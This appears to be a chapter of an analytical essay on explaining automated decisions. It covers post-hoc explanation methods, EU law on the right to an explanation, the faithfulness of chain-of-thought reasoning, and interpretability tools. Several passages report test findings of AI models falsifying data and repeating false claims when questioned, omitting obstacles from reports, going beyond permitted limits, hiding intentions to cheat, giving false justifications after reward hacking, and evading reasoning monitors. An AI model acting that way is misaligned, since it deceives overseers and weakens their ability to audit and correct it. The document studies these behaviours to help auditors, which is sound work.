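*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may challenge it. In an adversarial setting, the party that produces the explanation would prefer one that nobody can contest. It can choose the method, its settings, the reference population, and even the model, since many models are about equally accurate. Each choice may be defensible, so an institution may not need to cheat to produce an explanation that an outsider has no grounds to contest.

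Their experiments on standard datasets suggest that an institution can choose among many explanations for the same decision. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When two credit models reached the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. In a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations differed for a patient on whom they agreed. In a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same model trained on random labels. These results illustrate the choice available but don't estimate how often institutions exploit it. The problems were small and simple, and models with hundreds of features would probably offer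 more choice.

Bordt and colleagues also claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. This is right about the size of each feature's contribution, but it goes too far, because the model carried out one definite computation and statements about that computation can be true or false. For example, under the original rule, it is true that either sign was enough to flag the claim and false that both were needed, however we divide the credit between the two signs.

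Their premise of opposed interests plainly holds for a bank and a rejected applicant. It also holds for a benefits office once a claimant appeals. The office is supposed to have no interest in refusing valid claims, but an appeal makes it the other party in a dispute, and its staff have a decision to defend.

A regulator could reduce the freedom to choose an explanation by fixing the method, its settings and the reference population before any dispute arises, much as Kroll and colleagues proposed that institutions commit to their rules in advance. The choice among equally accurate models would remain open, and Bordt and colleagues regard that choice as the hardest for an examiner to challenge.

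They conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the supplied explanation and test the model directly for problems such as discrimination. This is good advice for an auditor, but it does not help a claimant, who usually cannot run the model and may have only the explanation.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, goes further and argues that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This objection is fair to raise against LIME, but it fails against a checked counterfactual, because "the model would have passed this claim without either sign" is a statement about the model itself, which a single run can confirm or refute. Leonelli would rather have experts write out the reasoning beforehand as a network of linked probabilities. A language model would only translate a claimant's documents into the network's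 terms and the result back into words, and the claimant could then dispute a particular link. The proposal is attractive for benefit decisions, but Leonelli concedes that reliable translation between language and the network is still unsolved.

### When a local explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2022 argument, ask how much an explanation of one case reveals about the model. They begin with a set of functions that contains everything the model might be, given what the recipient already knows. The decision on the case narrows this set to F_predict, the functions that give the same output on that case. The explanation narrows it again to F_explain, the functions for which the same explanation would also hold. They call the explanation informative if

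R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict)

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match labels assigned at random to n cases. If the explanation does not lower it, the functions consistent with the explanation can fit arbitrary outcomes on other cases just as well as the original set could.

With two warning signs, there are four kinds of claim. If the model is known to flag a claim with both signs, eight rules are possible. If each sign also has a Shapley value of 0.5, only two of those rules remain, "either is enough" and "both are needed". The explanation is informative in such a small case, but it does not settle what matters most to the claimant, which is whether one sign alone is enough for a flag.

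Most real models come from much larger sets. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are not informative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no splits) and not how deep it can be. A deep enough tree can produce the required SHAP values for one person and still fit any outcomes on a sample of others. If the recipient knows a maximum depth, the explanation becomes informative, provided n is large enough. Counterfactuals are not informative over all differentiable functions, but they become informative if the recipient knows a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. The same is largely true of gradients, the slopes that LIME approximates, except that the slope itself must also not change too quickly. An institution could therefore make its explanations more useful by disclosing such a limit, or by guaranteeing that the explanation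 stays nearly the same for similar cases.

The proofs seriously undermine the idea that one person's explanation reveals how a complex model treats everyone else. Günther and colleagues go further and conclude that, without such guarantees, nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local explanations. That doesn't follow, because a checked counterfactual shows what the model decides in one additional case. This leaves the complexity of a rich set of functions unchanged, but it may be exactly what a claimant needs to know about her own claim. Their definition measures what an auditor would learn about the model, not what a claimant would learn about her claim.

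### Two defences

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still help doctors. Its premise that an explanation can be useful without being faithful is sound. The paper cites experiments in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change, which is a real and testable kind of understanding. It also acknowledges studies in which explanations made decisions worse.

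They then argue that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements, but people still rely on them, so holding machines to a higher standard would be unfair. The comparison is weaker for public decisions than for medicine. An appeal body can question an official and check her answers against the file, and the courts that Caputo describes reject reasons made up afterwards.

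Hatherley and colleagues also claim that a good justification need not give the actual reason for a decision. They imagine a manager who rejects a proposal because it threatens his role but cites a lack of money. If money really is short, they consider the justification good. But they admit that it cannot reliably guide action, because the manager would still say no if the money became available. Such a justification is therefore inadequate for someone preparing an appeal, because she would fix the stated problem and lose again.

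*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the methods as tools for science. Its main example is a study of pancreatic tissue by Klein and colleagues, in which a model learned to recognise type 2 diabetes. The explanations suggested that fat cells lie closer to the pancreas's hormone-producing islets in people with the disease. The researchers then measured the distances and confirmed the pattern statistically. These measurements were independent of the model, so it hardly matters whether the explanation was faithful to it.

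Oh's premise that an approximation can lead to knowledge is convincing when such a check exists. An inquiry into a benefit decision has no equivalent of the tissue, because the claimant wants to know why the model flagged her, and measurements of the outside world cannot show that. Oh does not claim otherwise, since he assumes open models and leaves aside questions of ethics and responsibility.

Both defences concern settings where the parties broadly want the same thing, and Bordt and colleagues already accept post hoc explanations there. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about contested decisions, except on counterfactuals that someone independent has checked.

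### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to learn whether an organisation has used automated decision-making on them. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. The right applies at least to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation, but the preamble is not binding, and scholars argued for years over whether that right existed.

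The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the argument on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The organisation must describe the "procedure and principles" so that the person can tell which of their data it used (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). If it believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or a court, which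 weighs the interests on both sides.

The judgment refers to the procedure and principles "actually applied", which in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. A SHAP chart that relies on combinations of data no real person could have may not meet that requirement. Disclosing a complex formula is not enough either. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the claimant with two warning signs, such an explanation would have to mention both. If it mentioned only the changed account, she might correct that and still be flagged.

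Dun & Bradstreet supplied only an assessment, and the phone company refused the contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court had already held, in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. An institution therefore cannot always avoid the duty by leaving the last step to someone else. But the GDPR protects people, not companies, so supplier S-17 could not use it to find out how an agent had handled PR-2048.

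Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision seriously affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right still applies when a human signs off on it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

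Article 86's starting date is less clear than the dates for the logging duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, the date Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives for these systems. A deployer could therefore argue that no system falls under Article 86 yet. Until a court decides the point, a claimant can safely rely on the article only from 2 December 2027, and even then the exemption for older private systems may defeat her request.

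## The agent's own account of its reasons

A language model can write an explanation of its own decision, while a scoring model returns only a number that someone else has to explain. The company that bought from S-17 could ask its purchasing agent why it recommended approval for PR-2048, or open the trace and read the chain of thought the model wrote before making the recommendation. Both texts come from the same model and may use the same words, but an auditor should not give them equal weight.

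### Reasoning before the act and answers afterwards

If a model writes "the alert is old, but S-17 has had no problems since" in its reasoning, that sentence becomes part of the input from which it produces the recommendation. Unlike an answer the auditor obtains a week later, the sentence could have influenced the recommendation. It may still have made no difference, as Macar and colleagues found for remarks about self-preservation.

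To get the agent's account of its reasons, the auditor sends the model all or part of the trace, with a question. The model normally has no other memory of the run. Some systems discard the model's reasoning between conversation turns, so it may have to explain a decision without the reasoning that preceded it. If the provider has retired the model, a different one will answer. When the same model rereads the same context, it repeats much of the original computation, so an accurate answer is possible. But the answer doesn't have to draw on that computation, because the model has learned from many documents what good reasons for a purchase sound like and could give those instead.

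The wording of the question also affects the answer. An auditor who asks "Why did you rely on an out-of-date alert?" tells the model that the alert was out of date, which the original context may not have shown, and that the model relied on it, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

Tests of recent models are another reason for caution about an agent's own account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes findings by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, against 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. The behaviour was rare, but in those runs an investigator who relied on the agent would have been misled first by the labels and then by its answers. In *GPT-6.2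 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes OpenAI's assessment that two successors to GPT-6 Astra were more likely than it was to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such a report might omit the budget tool's timeout in a purchasing run, for example.

Asking the agent for an explanation can still give the investigator a lead. If the agent says that a delivery deadline determined its decision, the investigator can look for the deadline in the trace and replay the run without it.

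### The stockings on the table

People have a similar difficulty. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers preferred the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, they mentioned qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

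Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, so they infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. On this view, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause happens to be the one anyone would guess. Similarly, a purchasing agent that says it approved an order because the budget was sufficient may be right simply because that is the obvious reason to approve an order.

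K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends largely on when and how they give them. They had more confidence in people who think aloud during a task than in people who explain themselves later. Chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, which is a reason to prefer it to an explanation requested afterward. But the resemblance doesn't show that the chain of thought is accurate, so researchers have had to test that separately.

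### The hint experiment

The usual test of faithfulness plants a known influence and looks for it in the reasoning:

1. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, for example C.
2. They ask the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model switches to A, they count the hint as used.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, usually with the help of another model.
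5. They divide the number of mentions by the number of switches.

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, the score is 25%. As with a counterfactual replay, researchers also need to know how often the answer changes without a hint.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known results in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. Rates were also lower on harder questions.

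James Chua and Owain Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that models like these, trained to reason at length, named such cues significantly more often than models without that training.

The percentages are now out of date, and they were never stable properties of the models. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. It gives three likely reasons: its hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and its judging model counted a broader range of remarks as an acknowledgement. An institution should therefore not put much trust in a vendor's claim that a model is "75% faithful" unless it knows the hints and the judging criteria. Even at 74.8%, the reasoning left out the hint's influence in about one in four of the affected answers.

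For its 2026 models, OpenAI reports results on monitorability, a related but different property. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, for example if it never named the professor but always wrote down that it was about to break a rule. The newer results are therefore no evidence that the 25% figure has risen or fallen.

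### When a hint works without being named

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (ACL 2026) that the hint test treats an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A model's computation involves an enormous number of small operations, so any short text about it must leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the reasoning texts behind a changed answer did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on those texts.

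One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning had some effect on it, and the text passes. In many settings, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful texts passed, and in the best case 60% did. The figure reached 72% for a larger model. Another test trains the model to forget one step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the small models, at least half of the texts that could be tested passed.

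Zaman and Srivastava also separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint, c_h the reasoning written with it, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions, the effects are

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the original reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with the original reasoning and no hint, 0.25 with only the hint added, and 0.40 with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect 0.30, so most of the hint's influence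 passes through the reasoning. In the experiments with the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every small model and dataset, although the models never named the professor in their reasoning.

This is good evidence that such reasoning often affects the model's answer, but it is less reassuring for an auditor than for a researcher. A note in the purchasing file might mention that a director likes S-17, and the agent's reasoning might then dwell on S-17's punctual deliveries and pass quickly over its prices. If that text influenced the recommendation, it would pass the test with the three dots. A reader would still take it for an independent assessment of the supplier and never learn about the note. The reasoning is "faithful" in the sense that the model used it, but it leaves out the fact that matters most to a losing bidder.

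In their remaining experiment, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a model names the hint if it gets more chances. They generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k hint-following answers would also acknowledge the hint. For the professor's hint, this probability came close to 90% for one model with 16 attempts, while it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. For hints hidden in the formatting or in a data field, extra attempts hardly raised it. The researchers take the rise as a sign that a single text is incomplete, since repeated sampling brings out something it had no room for.

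Random variation is a simpler explanation that fits the same curves. If a model named the hint at random in 13% of its answers, at least one of 16 answers would name it about 89% of the time, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. If it named a hidden hint in 0.5% of answers, 16 attempts would raise that only to about 8%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random variation should produce similar growth for every type of hint, but it need not when the starting rates differ this much. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's experiment, Claude's explanations averaged 2,064 tokens when they omitted the hint and 1,439 when they disclosed it, which counts against the idea that models leave out hints for lack of space.

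Their judging model was also weak. Only 36% of the texts it flagged as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated two of the tests on texts that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions, so this flaw probably doesn't invalidate the argument. But it does show that scores from automated judges can be unreliable.

The modest version of the paper's claim is convincing. The absence of a hint from the reasoning does not prove that the reasoning is false. An investigator can also use the paper's method of regenerating the reasoning many times to see which considerations appear. If the director's preference appears in several of the new texts, it is worth testing whether that preference influenced the decision.

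### Does reading the reasoning help a reviewer?

An auditor who reads the reasoning can sometimes distinguish two runs whose actions look the same. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation. The model often asked for permission to go beyond the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains that an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model then sometimes went ahead. In a log of actions, it appears to have mistaken a vague reply for approval. In some runs, however, the model wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

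That sentence weakens the excuse of an honest misunderstanding, and nothing else in the record could have supplied it. It does not settle the matter, because Astra's reasoning also frequently raised the possibility that the whole environment was simulated. According to the system card, the Institute does not yet know how much this affected the model's behavior.

OpenAI compares monitors that see only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both, and finds that actions alone are enough to expose many highly destructive acts. Reasoning is more useful when a deliberate failure looks like an honest mistake, as when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Most disputed purchases and benefit decisions are ambiguous in this way, since a wrongly approved order looks the same whether the agent overlooked an alert or discounted it.

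But reading an agent's reasoning can also lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct suspicion. In another of the Institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it had only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reported these results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

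The card does not give the number of records or explain why the reviewer got worse, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings. The Institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. These may explain some of the misses, but the same model was the reviewer in both conditions, so they cannot explain the increase unless they concern the reasoning itself. Perhaps the reasoning made each violation seem justified, or perhaps the added length made the evidence harder to find. The miss rates also do not count false alarms. With the full reasoning, the reviewer may have correctly cleared some runs that it would otherwise have flagged.

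Exame also mentions experiments presented at ICML in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that monitoring actions had missed. The two sets of results are compatible, because reasoning adds information and some of it is an argument in the agent's favour.

An institution can get much of the benefit of reading an agent's reasoning, at less risk, if the reviewer records findings from the actions first. The reviewer can then use the reasoning to add suspicions, but needs outside evidence to remove any. In the Institute's test, this rule would have kept the miss rate at 19% or below but produced more false alarms. For the irregular purchase, the reviewer would flag the budget timeout. If the agent had then written in its reasoning that the funds were plainly available, someone would still have to check the budget before clearing the run.

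All this assumes that the institution has the agent's reasoning, but model providers commonly give customers a summary instead of the raw text. The summary is written afterwards, often by a different model, so it deserves no more weight than any other later account. Even specialist evaluators have limited access. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the Institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The Institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An auditor in a dispute with a vendor would have good reason to object to such a condition.

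### What training does to the text

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the software scores only the result, training does not directly reward the model for making its reasoning look good, which is a large part of why the reasoning is worth reading.

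Suppose a vendor also awards points whenever the reasoning cites the purchasing policy. If the scorer reads only the text, a model can earn those points by writing that it consulted the policy, whether or not it did. After enough training, the citation may appear in nearly every run, including those in which the policy had no effect, and the auditor could then no longer use it to tell careful runs from careless ones. Penalties have a similar effect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, under strong training pressure the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

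Rewarding models only for results does not guarantee honest explanations either. In one of Anthropic's experiments, models earned a reward for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The Decoder reports that they learned to exploit this but disclosed doing so in fewer than 2% of cases, and according to Exame they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers. In a separate attempt to make reasoning more open through reinforcement learning, disclosure soon levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

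OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is more troubling, because the company says it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text. Astra was nevertheless harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, which cites results from a set of more than 13,000 tasks, Astra altered its medium-length reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. If a model can change its reasoning text on request and still do its task, the text is a poorer guide to how it does the task.

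This ability grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It notes that the model became able to do more without written reasoning at the same time. This may matter more for governance agents. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concludes that the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Comparing an alert, a budget and a policy may well be such a task for a model of this class. If so, the text the model writes before a routine approval could be unrelated to how it reached that decision.

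Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and no sensible buyer would give a purchasing agent that instruction. OpenAI also presents Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious misconduct flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But OpenAI judged misconduct in this simulation from the chain of thought, so a model that wrote fewer incriminating things there would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Astra also did better in tests that scored its actions. In one of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

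A model's design can also weaken the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing each word. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the change in Astra's control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune interviewed mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

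No such standard exists, so a buyer should ask the vendor whether training ever scored the reasoning text, and keep the answer with the record of the model version. The buyer may need to ask again when the version changes. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### What a reason recorded at the time proves

If the log is protected against later changes, a recorded reason proves that the model produced those words before it acted. This means that nobody made up the reason after a complaint, and that the idea was available to the steps that followed. What else an auditor can infer depends on the recorded sentence. The following examples are invented for the irregular purchase.

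| In the chain of thought | What it establishes | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| "This supplier alert may be out of date." | The alert's age came up before the recommendation | Whether it made any difference |
| "The budget tool confirmed 80,000." | The model wrote a false statement, since the trace shows a timeout | Whether the recommendation depended on it |
| "A manager has cleared this request." | The model treated the request as cleared, at least in writing | Who the manager was, and whether that person had authority |
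| No mention of the director's preference | Very little | Whether the note about it changed the result |

A stated intention to follow a rule is weak evidence of compliance. In a subset of the Institute's runs, chosen because Astra was more likely to overstep in them, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning in every run but still often went beyond them.

An agent's reasoning can also be written with a reader in mind, even when it is written before the act. OpenAI tracks how often its models reason about how someone will grade or monitor them. Exame describes a later OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. A model that takes a replay for a test may reason differently than it did in the original run, so the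 investigator should look for such remarks in both.

None of these texts can establish a cause by itself. OpenAI uses a monitor to judge whether thoughts about oversight led to a model's behaviour, and it calls this judgement "necessarily not causal" even though it has the raw reasoning and the model. The US courts that Caputo describes require an agency's true reasons, given at the time. A chain of thought can meet the timing requirement, but whether it is true needs a separate test, either against the model's internal computation or by a counterfactual replay. For example, if the agent wrote that it chose supplier S-17 because it was cheap, a replay could double S-17's price to see whether the choice changes.

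## Evidence from inside the model

The other way to test a stated reason is to examine the computation behind it. A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each adjust it. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer's numbers determine the probability of each possible next token. Whatever made the purchasing agent likely to write "APPROVE" passed through its activations, whether or not it appeared in the chain of thought.

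Activations depend only on the model's weights and the text so far, so an institution that keeps both doesn't need to store the activations. An investigator can recalculate them by feeding the recorded text through the model. Because she supplies every token, including the ones the agent wrote, the text cannot diverge from the original as it can in a replay, although rounding still causes slight differences in the activations. Storing activations would also take far more space than storing the text. In a small model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, a run of 40,000 tokens produces about 8 gigabytes of activations from 160 kilobytes of text.

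Interpreting the activations is the hard part. Researchers often start with a probe, a simple formula trained to predict some fact from them. A probe might show that information about the alert's age was present when the agent made its recommendation, but not that the information had any effect.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests for an effect by replacing one part of the computation. For PR-2048, it would work like this:

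1. Run the model on the recorded text, which contains the stale alert, and note the probability of "APPROVE".
2. Run it on a second text that differs only in the alert, and save the activations.
3. Run the first text again, but replace the output of one component with its output from the second run.
4. Measure how far the probability of "APPROVE" falls.

The component might be an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the effect as

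NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Here a is the original text, a′ the altered one, M the component and Y the output, in this case the probability of approval. NIE stands for "natural indirect effect". An investigator can also work in the other direction, by starting from the altered text and restoring the component's original value:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the probability of approval is 0.90 with the stale alert and 0.30 with the current one. Replacing the component in the first run lowers the probability only to 0.80, so the NIE is 0.10. Restoring it in the second run raises the probability to 0.75, so the PIE is 0.45. This would happen if a second component carried much the same information and either was nearly enough to produce an approval. The example of the two warning signs involves the same problem.

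Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the NIE equals the PIE plus an interaction term, which is −0.35 here. The problem also occurs in real models. In GPT-2, an early language model, some attention heads have little measured effect until researchers disable the heads that normally do the same job. The two measures ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) when the original and altered texts differed by a single word, but the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in one version of the model when the texts differed more. An investigator should therefore change as little as possible, perhaps only the date on the alert, and patch in both directions.

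A counterfactual replay can already estimate how much the alert affected the recommendation. Patching adds the route that the influence took through the model.

### Attribution graphs

Patching is most useful when the investigator already suspects a component. Attribution graphs are meant to help her find one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each does many jobs, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a sum that ends in 5.

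For one prompt and one output token, the software calculates how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. It adds "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce and removes minor contributions. Researchers then label the remaining features and group them by hand. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the full method.

When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas features in Claude itself and activating those for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Almost every prompt they studied had several such paths operating at once, so an investigator may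 find more than one reason for a decision.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. They found no sign of that method in the graph, and a graph of the longer conversation showed the same active features. They suggest the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

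An auditor who checked the model's explanation would have found no error, since carrying the 1 does give 95, but the model had not reached its answer that way. This is a single example from an older model, so it is weak evidence of how often such explanations are false, but it is much more direct evidence than an inference from the model's answers.

In a second case, the misleading account was in the chain of thought itself. The model had to find cos(23423), which it could not calculate, and multiply it by 5. The user had suggested that the answer was 4. According to the graph, the model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, which it then gave as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. A hint experiment could have shown that the suggestion affected the answer, but the graph also showed how the model fitted the intermediate step to it. However,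 the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. The graph also could not show why the model used the suggestion, because the method copies the original model's attention patterns without tracing their causes.

### About a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Someone investigating PR-2048 has to explain one particular decision and can't move on to another prompt as a researcher can. Her chances are probably worse than one in four, because most of the published examples are a sentence or two long, while an agent's context can run to thousands of tokens. The estimate dates from March 2025, and better tools may have improved the success rate since.

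The graphs are also much more useful for explaining what a model did than what it failed to do. In one test, a disguised request led Claude to begin giving instructions for a bomb. The graph did not show why the features for refusing had stayed mostly inactive. The researchers found a plausible explanation only by comparing the graph with one from a prompt that the model had refused. This limitation matters for the irregular purchase, where the most important question may be why the agent did not escalate.

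An auditor who finds nothing suspicious also has only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important parts of a computation.

### Words the model could have used

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. This method needs less computation and reads activations as a list of words. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes its target as information that a model does not output but could if someone asked.

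For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how much a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer's activations at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts to capture what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say. Multiplying an activation by this average, J_ℓ, and then applying the model's usual conversion from final activations to tokens gives a ranked list of words.

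When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider component of the activations for the ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

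The directions that correspond to words account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The model's reports seem to depend almost entirely on this part, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the J-space part of the concept with another item's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced everything outside the J-space.

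Other computations bypass the J-space. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the list both when the task was to name an author and when it was to continue the passage. The model named a Spanish-language author when asked for one, but it named Victor Hugo after the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. After the same replacement, it still continued the passage in Spanish.

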